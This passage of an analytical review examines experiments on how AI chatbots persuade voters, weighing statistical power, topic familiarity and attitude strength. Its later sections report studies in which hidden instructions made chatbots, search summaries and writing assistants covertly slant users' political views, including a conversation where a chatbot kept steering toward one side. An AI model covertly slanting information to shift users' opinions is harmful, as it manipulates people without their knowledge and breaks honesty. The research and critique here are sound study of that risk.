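For their experiments on the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues used an algorithm called a causal forest instead of choosing a few traits in advance. The algorithm searched for traits that separate people the chatbot moved a lot from people it moved little.

The algorithm builds each decision tree in the forest by finding a trait and a cut-off, such as being over 45, that split participants into two groups with very different persuasive effects. It then splits each of those groups in the same way, and so on. A single tree will pick up chance patterns in the sample, so the algorithm grows many trees on different random parts of the data and averages them. Lin and colleagues also set aside some participants while growing the forest and used them to estimate the effects, which gives some protection against mistaking a chance pattern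 for a real one.

In Canada the algorithm could choose among 19 traits. They included education, political interest, political involvement, age, income, gender, ethnicity, place of residence, belief in God, trust in AI and everyday use of AI. The rest were people's preferred candidate, how likely they were to vote, their political views overall and on social and economic issues, how warmly they felt towards each of the two main parties, and how much weight they gave to policy when choosing a candidate. The Polish list was nearly the same but left out ethnicity.

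The researchers ranked the traits by how often and how early the trees split on them. Trust in AI ranked first in Canada, where people who trusted AI more moved further. Age ranked first in Poland, where older people moved less. The algorithm could also split on education and political interest in both countries, but neither trait ranked first in either one.

Education and interest may still matter, because the ranking shows how useful each trait was for dividing the sample, which isn't the same as how much the effect varies with it. Age has dozens of possible cut-offs, whereas surveys usually record education in a handful of levels, which leaves fewer places to split. And if political interest and political involvement largely measure the same thing, some trees will split on one and some on the other, so each will rank lower than a single combined measure would.

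Differences in knowledge could even explain the age result, since older people have had more time to learn about politics and settle on a party. But older people may also be less used to chatbots or more set in their ways. The algorithm can hold education and interest constant while it varies age, but it can't do the same for knowledge because neither experiment's list of traits included a test of what people knew.

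The top-ranked trait was trust in AI in Canada but age in Poland, which is another reason for caution. The difference between the countries may be real, but the Canadian forest drew on only 766 people, and with so many traits to choose from, the top of the ranking could easily change in a new sample. Lin and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and post hoc, meaning they decided on it after seeing the data.

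### Measured knowledge in the British experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues tested political knowledge with the two questions about Parliament and recorded education on a scale from some high school to a PhD. Their published comparisons are mainly between models, instructions and training methods, not between kinds of people, but two of their results bear indirectly on whether less informed people move more.

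Tailoring arguments to individuals has a small benefit, which Hackenburg and colleagues take as support for theories in which people differ only slightly in how they respond to messages. That inference is about which message works best for each person, not how much each person's beliefs change.

The other result comes from reweighting the sample, which was made up of volunteers from an online panel. The researchers repeated key analyses with more weight on groups the panel underrepresents, so that the sample matched the British census in age, sex and education. The results were substantively the same. If people with less education moved much further, giving them more weight should have raised the average shift.

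Reweighting the panel to match the population's education levels can rule out a very large difference between graduates and non-graduates, but not a moderate one. Suppose that graduates make up 60% of the panel and 35% of the population, and that a conversation moves graduates 8 points and everyone else 12. The unweighted average is then 9.6 points and the weighted average 10.6. A researcher might well describe those figures as substantively the same, although non-graduates moved 50% further than graduates. Reweighting also tests for differences by education rather than knowledge, and a retired electrician who follows politics closely may know more about it than a recent chemistry graduate.

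The later British study comparing AI with expert debaters comes closer to measuring topic knowledge. AI's lead over the debaters was wider among people who knew less about the issue, but this may only mean that the debaters did worse with them. For example, if AI moved less informed people by 12 points and the debaters moved them by 6, AI's lead would be 6 points. If AI moved better informed people by 13 points and the debaters moved them by 9, its lead would be only 4 points, even though AI moved this group slightly more.

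### Campaign messages before AI

Political scientists studied this question for decades before chatbots, mostly by looking at the effects of news coverage and campaign advertising. Researchers disagree about what that work shows. According to Aldahoul and colleagues, studies in this field tend to find that "only politically unsophisticated or uninformed voters are susceptible" to influence. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which new information moves people's attitudes "largely independent of their starting beliefs, demographics, or context".

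The two summaries may be less contradictory than they look. Many older conclusions concern votes in elections, where well-informed people often have a firm party loyalty and weigh a message against everything else they have heard. The experiments behind the second summary show people a message directly and then ask about it, often on an issue they have thought little about. Zaller's distinction between receiving and accepting a message is also compatible with both patterns, since an experiment removes most of the differences in who receives it.

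Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a study of the 2020 presidential election by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, which found that voters were easier to persuade with information about candidates they knew less about. A candidate can be unfamiliar to nearly everybody, including people who know a great deal about politics. The study is therefore better evidence that persuasion varies by topic than that uninformed voters are easier to persuade, though it is sometimes taken to show the latter.

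The advertising experiments are also weak evidence for equal movement because their average effects are tiny. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments with campaign advertisements and concluded that the effects were small regardless of who saw them. Aldahoul and colleagues report that the advertisements moved vote choice by an average of 0.7 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If uninformed voters had moved twice as far as informed ones, and the two groups were equally large, the effects would have been about 0.9 and 0.5 points. No realistic experiment could distinguish these effects. If a conversation with an AI moves people 10 points on average, the same twofold difference would be 13.3 points against 6.7. AI persuasion therefore offers a better test than most earlier political science material of whether less informed people move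 more.

Direct comparisons confirm that conversations now change opinions more than advertisements do. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 participants. In one, some participants watched a 43-second video arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the proposal with an LLM that argued for it. The video raised support for the proposal by 13.5 percentage points, and the LLMs raised it by 20.3.

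The same work contains a hint that people differ a good deal in how they respond to persuasion. Chen and colleagues had no usable video group for the minimum wage, so they used an estimate from an earlier experiment, in which a video increased opposition to a higher minimum wage by 9.7 points. The two samples differed slightly in political views, age, sex and race. When the researchers reweighted the earlier sample to match the new one, the estimate fell to 5.9 points. Such a large drop suggests that the video's effect varied strongly with some of those traits, although the new figure also comes from a different method of estimation, which may account for part of the drop. The traits did not include education or knowledge, but the result is some evidence against the idea that everyone moves by about the same amount.

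In the second experiment, each model argued against the participant's initial opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support by 26.2 points among people who had opposed a policy, but raised opposition by only 11.8 points among people who had supported one. The other three models also moved opponents more than supporters. Opponents may have been easier to persuade, or the arguments for these two policies may have been better than the arguments against them. The experiment can't separate these explanations because researchers can't randomly assign prior opinions.

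Chen and colleagues' results also weaken one reason to expect novices to move more, which is that AI persuades through facts and novices have more facts to learn. They reused the instruction that had worked best in the British experiments, which was to present facts and evidence. Averaged over all the models, it worked no better than a plain instruction to persuade. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but roughly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 points to 11.0.

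When the researchers had an LLM rate the conversations, how far people moved had almost no association with heavier use of sources and numbers, but a strong association with suggestions for concrete action, such as signing a petition. We can't tell from the ratings what caused the movement, because the models didn't use these strategies at random. A model may suggest signing a petition only once a person has started to agree. But if the newest models persuade in several ways, having heard the facts before may protect people less than the information account implies.

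### How large a difference could the experiments have missed?

"No significant difference" can mean that two groups moved equally or that the experiment was too small to tell. We can work out roughly which applies from the published figures.

For political interest in the steered conversations of Aldahoul and colleagues, the odds ratio of 0.76 and its p-value imply a standard error of about 0.14 on the logarithmic scale. An effect has an 80% chance of being detected if its true value is about 2.8 standard errors from zero, or 0.39 on that scale. People one standard deviation below average in interest would then move about 14 percentage points, and people one standard deviation above average about 7. The experiment could therefore reliably detect a twofold difference but not one much smaller, and the correction for multiple tests raises the threshold further.

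The researchers recruited in waves of 500 and planned to stop early if they were unlikely to find an effect of unsteered models. They stopped for that reason after about 1,500 people. This was a sensible way to save money on the main question, but it didn't take the moderators into account. Still, continuing to the planned maximum of 2,000 would have reduced the standard errors by only about 13%.

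The Canadian experiment by Lin and colleagues had similar limits. In the condition they used for the causal forest, the average gap between people who had talked to the two opposing chatbots was 10 points, with a standard error of 1.29. If the sample were split in half by education, the difference between the two halves' gaps would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. The true difference would have to be about 7 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The gap could therefore be 13 points in the less educated half and 7 in the more educated half without the experiment reliably detecting the difference.

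The role of knowledge is even harder to detect when researchers measure a substitute for it. Suppose that in the steered conversations, people one standard deviation below average in political knowledge move 14 points and those one standard deviation above average move 7. If researchers instead measure breadth of news use, and it has a correlation of 0.4 with knowledge but no influence of its own, they would see only 40% of that difference. People one standard deviation below average in news use would move about 12 points, and those one standard deviation above would move about 9. Detecting this smaller difference as reliably as the original one would take about six times as many participants. A null result for news use is therefore compatible with a large role for knowledge.

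Online panels may also hide differences because of who joins them. Their members have volunteered to read and write for money, and researchers often screen them further. Hackenburg and colleagues required participants to write a few coherent sentences about what they would change in the world before taking part. This screening improves data quality, but it probably removes some of the people least interested in public affairs. If a sample includes hardly anyone from the least informed tenth of the population, it can't show how far a chatbot would move them.

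Hackenburg and colleagues point out that persuasive effects in online samples correlate strongly with effects in nationally representative ones. This supports using online samples to compare messages or models, but it gives less support for using them to compare people, because messages can keep the same ranking in two samples even if one contains far fewer uninformed people.

Of these experiments, the British ones come closest to having enough people for a precise answer. They collected 76,977 sets of answers from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. Suppose that only a tenth of the answers came from control groups and that ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points. Comparing equal halves of the sample by political knowledge would then give a standard error of about 0.6 points, and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.7 points. Since the average effect was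 9.4 points, that would be a difference between roughly 10.2 points in one half and 8.6 in the other. A two-question quiz would put some people in the wrong half. If it misplaced a quarter of each half, the smallest difference the data could reliably detect would double to about 3.4 points, or roughly 11 against 8.

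## Are unfamiliar topics easier to move than familiar ones?

Researchers have found differences between topics much more easily than differences between people. In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, the gap between people who had talked to opposing chatbots was about eight times as wide on a state ballot question about psychedelic drugs as on the choice between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. Voters had presumably heard far less about psychedelics, so opinions on unfamiliar topics may be easier to move. But the two votes differed in several other ways, and none of these experiments varied familiarity on its own.

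### Four votes in three countries

Lin and colleagues began with the American presidential election. Between 22 August and 5 September 2024, 2,306 people rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly Harris) to 100 (strongly Trump). They then chose the policy issue that mattered most to their vote or, in a random half of the sample, the personal quality they most wanted in a candidate, and explained why. A chatbot that could search the internet used these answers to argue for either Harris or Trump in a three-round conversation. Afterwards, people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot and those who had talked to the pro-Trump one were 2.9 points apart. About a third of the effect remained when the researchers contacted people again, 41 days later on average.

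In the week before the election, the researchers ran a smaller experiment on Question 4, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelic substances. The 501 participants first rated their support from 0 to 100. People between 20 and 80 talked to a chatbot that argued for either a yes or a no vote. Strong opponents (below 20) talked to either a chatbot that argued for a yes vote or a control chatbot, and strong supporters (above 80) talked to either one that argued for a no vote or a control. Nobody with an extreme opinion heard arguments for their own side, so the experiment avoided cases where a rating had too little room to move for an effect to show.

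The other two experiments, around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, followed the presidential design but covered only policy issues. Some participants talked to restricted chatbots, such as one that had to avoid facts and evidence. The table shows the results for the unrestricted chatbots.

| Vote | People compared | Comparison | Difference (points on a 0–100 scale) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
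| US president, 2024 | 2,306 | Pro-Trump and pro-Harris chatbots | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canada, 2025 | 766 | Pro-Poilievre and pro-Carney chatbots | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Poland, 2025 | 523 | Pro-Nawrocki and pro-Trzaskowski chatbots | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Psychedelics, people at 20–80 | 193 | Yes and no chatbots | 22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |
| Psychedelics, strong opponents | 99 | Yes chatbot and control | 14.8 | 6.0 to 23.7 |
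| Psychedelics, strong supporters | 209 | No chatbot and control | 5.6 | 2.3 to 8.9 |

The last two rows measure movement in one direction, while the others add up movement in both directions. If two opposing chatbots were equally persuasive, a 22.7-point gap between them means each moved people about 11 points in its own direction.

Stated votes moved by amounts similar to the shifts on the 0–100 scale, so the contrast between the presidential elections in the United States and Poland isn't a quirk of that scale. In the United States, the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of people who would vote for Harris by 3.1 percentage points relative to the pro-Trump one, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 2.2. The increases in Poland were 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki, and those in Canada were 8.4 for Mark Carney's party and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre's.

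### Was it familiarity?

In their published exchange with the referees of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the researchers suggest that further facts had less impact on Americans because they had already received a great deal of information about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. Several of the results fit this explanation.

When the researchers forbade the chatbots to use facts, the gap between opposing chatbots fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. These smaller gaps are close to the 2.9-point gap in the United States, where the chatbots did use facts. This similarity would make sense if American voters had already heard most of the relevant facts, since hearing them again would add little.

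The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of facts, though, because the instruction in the Canadian experiment also ruled out "critical thinking" and reason-based persuasion. Chen and colleagues point out that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation generally, and so less persuasive for reasons unrelated to missing information.

The presidential experiment also randomised whether the chatbots discussed policy or a candidate's character. The gap between the chatbots was about 3.8 points for policy and 1.9 for character. Americans had been hearing about Trump's character for years and may have known less about where the candidates stood on issues such as clean energy. But policy conversations may be more persuasive for other reasons. They were also more accurate, and a list of policy achievements may make a better argument than a claim that somebody is trustworthy.

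In the Massachusetts experiment, the researchers also asked about drugs that weren't on the ballot. Among people without extreme views, those who had talked to the yes chatbot ended 8.9 points more favourable to legalising drugs in general than those who had talked to the no chatbot, and 5.3 points more favourable to legalising synthetic drugs. On cannabis, which Massachusetts had already legalised, the gap was only 2.6 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is only weak evidence that views on a familiar drug may be harder to shift, because the chatbots argued about psychedelics, and evidence that psychedelics can treat depression gives people little reason to reconsider cannabis. The estimates for cannabis and synthetic drugs are also too imprecise to show that the two effects differ.

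### What else differed between the votes?

The main comparison between psychedelics and the presidency overstates the difference, because the 22.7-point figure for psychedelics excludes everyone who started below 20 or above 80. The presidential figure includes everyone, and many of them started at 0 or 100, where ceiling effects are strongest.

Ceiling effects could explain at most half of the contrast. If nobody had room to move towards their own candidate, the whole presidential gap of 2.9 points would come from movement in one direction. The fair comparison would then be with half of 22.7, or about 11 points, which is still about four times as large.

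The chatbots' instructions also differed. In the presidential experiment, the researchers told the chatbot to encourage its candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the other side's supporters from voting. A Harris supporter talking to the pro-Trump chatbot might therefore hear both that Trump was the better candidate and that voting wasn't worth the trouble. The researchers suspect that this mixed message weakened the effect, and they dropped the instruction in Canada. Better instructions could explain part of the rise from 2.9 points to 10, even if voters' knowledge didn't differ.

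Party loyalty could also explain the difference. In the US presidential race, voters were choosing between two parties, and many had voted for the same one all their lives. Canada and Poland have more than two competitive parties, so switching may come more easily. The Massachusetts ballot question had no candidate to be loyal to. The timing also differed, with the US presidential conversations taking place about two months before election day and the Massachusetts ones in the final week.

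Differences in political interest between the samples probably don't explain why the American presidential race was hard to influence. On a 0–100 scale, average interest was 61 in the American presidential sample, 59 in the Canadian and 64 in the Polish. The Poles were the most interested in politics, yet the gap between opposing chatbots was more than three times as wide among them as among the Americans. The American race itself, or how the researchers studied it, probably mattered more than participants' interest in politics.

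The most basic weakness is that nobody measured familiarity. Ranking the votes from the well-known presidential race to the obscure ballot question is plausible, but that judgement was made after seeing the results. Poilievre had led the Canadian opposition since 2022 and was not obscure to Canadians. There were also only four votes, which is few data points for a claim about topics. If the effect sizes fell in random order, there would be a one-in-twelve chance that the presidential race had the smallest effect and the ballot question the largest.

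### Candidates in the same election

Campaign research can remove some of these differences by comparing two candidates in one election. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla did this for the 2020 presidential race and found that voters were easier to persuade with information about the candidate they knew less about. The country, date and party system were the same for both candidates, so these factors can't explain the result. This is better evidence for the effect of familiarity than the contrast between Massachusetts and the presidency, although it concerns campaign information, not conversations with AI.

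Familiarity also helps to explain why persuasion in presidential races is generally so weak. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the chatbot experiments, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. People who see an advertisement about a presidential candidate have usually heard its main claim already, but a fact about a candidate for county treasurer may be the only thing a voter knows about that person.

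But neither Broockman and Kalla nor Lin and colleagues could randomise which candidate was familiar. Voters who know little about a candidate usually haven't formed a firm opinion either. They may be open to a new fact because it is new, or because they have only a weak opinion to change.

### The same people, two well-known issues

Chen and colleagues randomly assigned people from the same pool to one of two issues: lower college tuition for illegal immigrants or a rise in the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. This avoided a problem that affects comparisons between countries. Across two experiments, they tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that were at or near the frontier in 2025.

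In the first experiment, chatbots argued for the lower tuition and against the higher minimum wage. They raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points and opposition to the minimum wage increase by 13.6. The gap between the two issues mostly disappears on the original five-point agreement scale, where the effects were 0.57 and 0.52 points.

The reason is that more people started out close to changing sides on tuition. On average, participants initially rated the minimum wage increase 4.2 out of 5 and the tuition policy 2.8. Comparing topics by the share of people who change sides can therefore make opinion on one topic look easier to move just because it is more evenly divided.

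In the second experiment, where each chatbot argued against the participant's initial opinion, how far participants moved depended more on the direction of the argument than on the issue. Averaged over the four models, opponents of the tuition policy moved 0.73 points towards it, while supporters moved only 0.24 points away. On the minimum wage, supporters moved further, shifting 0.64 points away while opponents shifted 0.43 points towards it. The average of the two directions was about half a point for both issues.

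Topic familiarity can't explain a threefold difference within a single topic. Differences in persuadability or in the quality of the arguments might. Another possible reason is that opponents of lower tuition had often heard the case against the policy but seldom the case for it. If so, the familiarity of the arguments matters, and many people may never have properly encountered one side of a widely discussed issue.

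The ranking of the models was fairly stable across issues, which suggests that the most persuasive models' advantage isn't limited to one subject. The experiments covered only two issues, both long debated in American politics, so they provide little evidence about obscure ones.

### What a comparison of hundreds of topics could show

A proper test needs many topics. Hackenburg and colleagues covered 707 political issues in more than 91,000 conversations, but their main results are averages across issues. A ranking of the issues by how far people moved would be mostly noise, so it couldn't reliably show what the top ones have in common.

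If the conversations were spread evenly, each issue would have about 130. If a tenth of those were controls and ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for initial opinions, the estimated effect for a single issue would have a standard error of about 6 points. If true effects varied between issues with a standard deviation of only 3 points, the issues with the largest estimated effects would rank highest mostly by chance.

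The same data could still answer the question about familiarity if a separate group of people rated how much they had heard about each issue. The researchers could then test whether effects fall as familiarity rises. Chance errors largely cancel out across 707 issues, so under the same assumptions they would have a good chance of detecting a decline of 0.7 points for each standard deviation of familiarity. Even a clear decline would not prove that unfamiliarity was the cause, because obscure issues may also be more technical, less tied to parties or less likely to affect people's lives.

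### Unfamiliar topics or weak opinions?

Attitude strength is the main alternative explanation to familiarity, and the two usually occur together. People may be harder to persuade on a familiar topic because they start with a firmer opinion, which gives the chatbot's answer less weight under the Bayesian formula, or because they already know most of what the chatbot tells them, which leaves little new evidence to weigh. The first reason would also apply to someone who is certain of an opinion but knows nothing about the subject, and the second to someone who knows a great deal but hasn't made up their mind.

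Opinions about Harris and Trump were unusually stable. In Lin and colleagues' presidential experiment, people's initial preferences and their assigned conversation together accounted for 94% of the variation in final preferences, compared with 79% in Canada and Poland. This is consistent with firm opinions, but the firmness could come from party loyalty, years of exposure to the candidates, or both.

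The Massachusetts results are harder to explain by attitude strength. People with extreme opinions of the ballot measure moved almost as far as people without them. Strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards a yes vote and strong supporters moved 5.6 points towards a no vote, a total of 20.4 points. For people in the middle, the gap between the two chatbots was 22.7 points. The 20.4-point total is imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly 11 to 30, and people at the ends of the scale had more room to move. Still, if extreme opinions on psychedelics had been even roughly as firm as opinions on Trump, the total should have been far smaller.

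An extreme answer can reflect a weak opinion. A person may answer 5 out of 100 because psychedelics sound dangerous, without having thought about it for more than a minute. The experiment didn't separate these people from those who had opposed drug legalisation for decades. We also can't conclude much from the difference between opponents and supporters, because it wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the researchers removed a sentence speculating about it.

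Evidence on conspiracy theories also suggests that people with strong opinions can still change their minds. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* notes that conversations with AI have reduced belief in conspiracy theories by amounts similar to the effects it found in Canada, Poland and Massachusetts. Committed believers often know their theory well, but they may never have seen a detailed rebuttal of their particular evidence. This again suggests that persuasion depends on whether the arguments are new to people rather than whether the topic is.

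By contrast, Lin and colleagues, using causal forests, found smaller effects among people more involved in politics. These people probably hold stronger opinions, but they have probably also heard more of the arguments, so the result supports both explanations equally.

### A small experiment on defence spending

Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, looked at whether people's values affect how they respond to a chatbot. Their 336 American participants rated on an eight-point scale whether the government should decrease or increase defence spending, then rated it again after talking to one of three chatbots. One chatbot argued for lower spending, one argued for higher spending, and one took no side. Both persuasive chatbots appealed to financial prudence. The one arguing for lower spending stressed waste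 and deficits, and the other stressed the economic value of a strong military.

Ratings fell by 0.44 points on average after the chatbot favoring lower spending, fell by 0.25 after the neutral one and rose by 0.18 after the one favoring higher spending. Only the effect of the chatbot favoring higher spending differed significantly from that of the neutral one. The gap between the opposing chatbots was 0.63 points, equivalent to about 9 on a 0–100 scale. The effect on one of the oldest questions in American politics was therefore about as large as in the Canadian election.

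If strong opinions make people harder to persuade, moderates should have moved further than liberals and conservatives. The share of each group who raised their rating, minus the share who lowered it, differed between the two persuasive chatbots by 25 percentage points for conservatives, 38 for moderates and 50 for liberals. This puts moderates in the middle, but only 38 moderates talked to a persuasive chatbot, and the figures are too uncertain to rank the groups.

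Wise and colleagues put more weight on signs of backfire. A third of the conservatives who talked to the chatbot that argued for lower spending ended up wanting to spend more, which the researchers read as resistance to a message that clashed with their values. But a quarter of conservatives also wanted to spend more after talking to the neutral chatbot, and with 35 people in each group, the difference is three people. Among liberals, 11% wanted to spend less after talking to the chatbot that argued for higher spending, compared with 13% after the neutral chatbot. Many of the others the researchers counted as resisting kept their original rating, which isn't a backfire in the usual sense.

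The study also provides little direct evidence about attitude strength. Political affiliation is a rough substitute for it, since a committed conservative may have no firm view on the defence budget, while a moderate in the navy may have a very firm one. The researchers excluded 178 of the 514 people they recruited because they lost their connection, skipped part of the survey or exchanged too few messages. If people with strong opinions were more likely to quit talking to a chatbot that annoyed them, the remaining sample would make strong opinions look easier to change than they are.

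### An experiment that could separate them

To separate the effect of an unfamiliar topic from that of a weakly held opinion, researchers would have to vary familiarity and opinion strength independently. They could start with a few dozen real but obscure proposals that almost nobody knows or has an opinion about, such as changes to a distant state's water law. Over a week, a random half of the participants would read balanced briefings on one proposal, while the rest read about something unrelated. Separately, a random half of each group would write down a position on the proposal and defend it to another participant, which tends to make people more committed to it. Everyone would then take a short quiz, say how certain they were, and talk to either a persuasive chatbot or a control.

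If familiarity protects people, the briefings should reduce the persuasive effect even among people who never defended a position. If attitude strength protects them, defending a position should reduce the effect even among people who read nothing. If ratings vary by 20 points after allowing for initial opinions, about 2,000 people would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference due to either factor, because each factor divides the whole sample in half.

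The briefings might themselves make people more certain, and defending a position might lead people to learn more about it. The quiz and the certainty ratings would detect these effects but not remove them. A better approach is to vary what the chatbot says to people who have read the briefing. Half would hear arguments from the briefing, and the other half would hear equally good arguments that the briefing left out. Both halves would know the topic equally well and, on average, hold their opinions equally firmly. If the second half changed their opinions more, the difference would have to come from hearing something new.

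## What happens when the slant is hidden?

Most of the chatbots described so far openly argued a case. Participants usually didn't know that researchers had told the chatbot to persuade them, but they could see which side it was on. Other kinds of slant are harder to spot. A summary can be accurate in every statement and still favor one side by leaving out half the evidence, and a writing assistant can favor one side by suggesting some ideas and not others. People who know little about a subject are at a disadvantage because it takes some knowledge to notice what is missing. It is less clear whether they also change their minds more, because few experiments on hidden slant have measured participants' knowledge.

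### Slanted chatbots on obscure topics

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a chatbot with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant. All three versions ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, and the slant came from a hidden instruction attached to each message. The researchers didn't tell participants about the slant until the experiment was over.

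In one task, participants learned about two obscure policies, one that conservatives tend to support and one that liberals tend to support. The conservative policy was either covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder, or a unilateral foreign policy. The liberal policy was either zoning for apartment buildings or the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife protection law. Participants rated their support, asked the chatbot whatever they liked and rated their support again.

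The table shows coefficients from an ordinal logistic regression. A positive number means people moved further in the conservative direction than those who talked to the neutral chatbot, and a negative number means they moved further in the liberal direction. A coefficient of 1.4 means the odds of a more conservative shift were about four times as high. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

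| Policy usually supported by | Participants | Chatbot | Everyone | People with no prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Democrats | Liberal | −0.85* | −0.97* |
| Conservatives | Democrats | Conservative | 0.98* | 0.89* |
| Conservatives | Republicans | Liberal | −0.79* | −0.88 |
| Conservatives | Republicans | Conservative | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Liberals | Democrats | Liberal | 0.01 | −0.58 |
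| Liberals | Democrats | Conservative | 1.44* | 1.70* |
| Liberals | Republicans | Liberal | 0.20 | −0.64 |
| Liberals | Republicans | Conservative | 1.42* | 1.34* |

The slanted chatbots moved people in five of the eight cases, including people from the opposite party. In the other three, people probably had little room to move further. Republicans already leaned towards the conservative policies, and even the neutral chatbot made both parties more favourable to the liberal ones.

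One conversation shows how the slant could work. A Republican asked the conservative chatbot about apartment zoning, then decided to support it because it would help people who couldn't afford to buy a home. The chatbot agreed that it could help renters, then brought up overcrowding, traffic and falling property values. When the participant replied that a lot depended on location and rent, the chatbot returned to opponents' arguments about traffic and neighbourhood character. The participant thanked it for raising points they hadn't thought of and decided against the policy. The objections are real, but the chatbot kept returning to one side of the debate.

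Between 53% and 75% of participants, depending on party and type of policy, said they knew nothing about the policy beforehand. Fisher and colleagues repeated the analysis with only these people and found similar results. The liberal chatbot's effect on Republicans was no longer significant (p = .09), but the coefficient was slightly larger, so the smaller sample probably explains the change.

The similar results show that a slanted chatbot can shape new opinions as well as change existing ones, but prior knowledge may still matter. The full sample includes the people who knew nothing, so comparing the two groups understates any gap between people who knew nothing and people who knew something. A direct comparison would also be very imprecise, because only about 12 to 24 people in each party who knew something about a given type of policy talked to each version of the chatbot. In five of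 the eight rows, people with no knowledge moved further towards the chatbot's side than the full sample did, and in three they moved less. But the coefficients for people with no knowledge have standard errors of 0.4 to 0.5, so these differences could easily be chance.

In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They submitted a first budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then submitted a final one. Between the two budgets, Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot moved 8.4% of the money out of education and welfare, most of it to veterans' services. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot moved the same share into education and welfare, mostly from public safety. Compared with the changes after talking to the neutral chatbot, the shifts in education were significant in both groups,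 while the shifts in welfare fell just short of significance.

When learning about policies, 81% of participants began by asking the chatbot what the policy was, and only about 6% asked for its opinion. In the budget task, 48% asked for its opinion. The slant therefore influenced both people looking up a fact and people who wanted advice.

The slant worked mainly through framing, the choice of which aspects of a subject to stress. Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the budget conversations and found no significant difference in the persuasion techniques the three chatbots used, such as appeals to values or authority, so watching for unusual rhetoric would have done little to help users detect the slant. But the chatbots stressed different subjects. The conservative one talked more about security and safety, while the liberal one differed from the neutral one mainly in how much it discussed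 fairness and the economy.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is now several generations old, but the newer models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested also changed people's opinions. They did so only when given an undisclosed instruction.

### Search summaries that leave out one side

The chatbots in these experiments could introduce new arguments as well as leave some out. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of omission in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed twelve results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral.

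For most participants, the page also included an AI summary of about 100 words. GPT-4o had written it from the same twelve results, with an instruction to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The control group saw the results without a summary, so it had access to all the same facts. The summary could only change which facts people noticed, remembered or took seriously. (It also repeated the facts on one side, which may have contributed to the effect.)

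On a six-point scale, the summary of benefits made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable than in the control group, and the summary of harms made them 0.40 points less favourable. Both effects are about a quarter of a standard deviation. The summary of harms had a larger effect at the top of the page than in the middle.

Of the studies on hidden slant, this experiment tests prior knowledge most directly, although it relies on self-ratings. Participants rated on a six-point scale how familiar they were with the health effects of their topic. For the summary of benefits, each extra point of familiarity reduced the effect on attitudes by 0.19 points (p = .003). If the effect was 0.38 points for someone of average familiarity, it was about 0.57 for someone one point below average and 0.19 for someone one point above. The effect on people's intentions, such as whether they planned to drink raw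 milk, varied similarly with familiarity.

The results for the summary of harms don't similarly support the idea that less informed people shift more. Its effect on attitudes did not detectably vary with familiarity (p = .63). Its effect on intentions was, if anything, larger among people who said they were more familiar with the topic, though this could be chance (p = .10). If unfamiliarity made people easier to influence in general, it should have done so whichever side the summary favored.

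Xu and colleagues suggest that people who knew less found the benefits new and therefore more persuasive. This could explain the difference between the two summaries if people had heard more about the risks of raw milk and sweeteners than about their benefits. Whether people had already heard an argument would then matter more than how much they knew about the topic overall.

The timing of the question also allows another explanation. Participants rated their familiarity after seeing the page, so that the question wouldn't draw attention to the topic in advance. Someone who learned a lot from the summary may have concluded that they hadn't been familiar with the topic. People who were easily persuaded would then have given themselves low ratings, making low familiarity look like the cause of their persuasion. Asking the question a week earlier would have avoided this problem.

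Xu and colleagues deliberately made their summaries one-sided, but AI news summaries seem to be much less slanted in practice. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that only 2.6% of neutral articles gained an ideological slant when AI browsers summarised them, and 1.6% gained a partisan one. The summaries removed bias more often than they introduced it. However, comparing a summary with its source article can't show whether the AI's selection of articles was slanted.

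### Writing assistants that suggest ideas

A writing assistant can influence people without answering any question. In an experiment for *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two thirds had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue the text. Hidden instructions made the suggestions favour social media for half of this group and criticise it for the other half.

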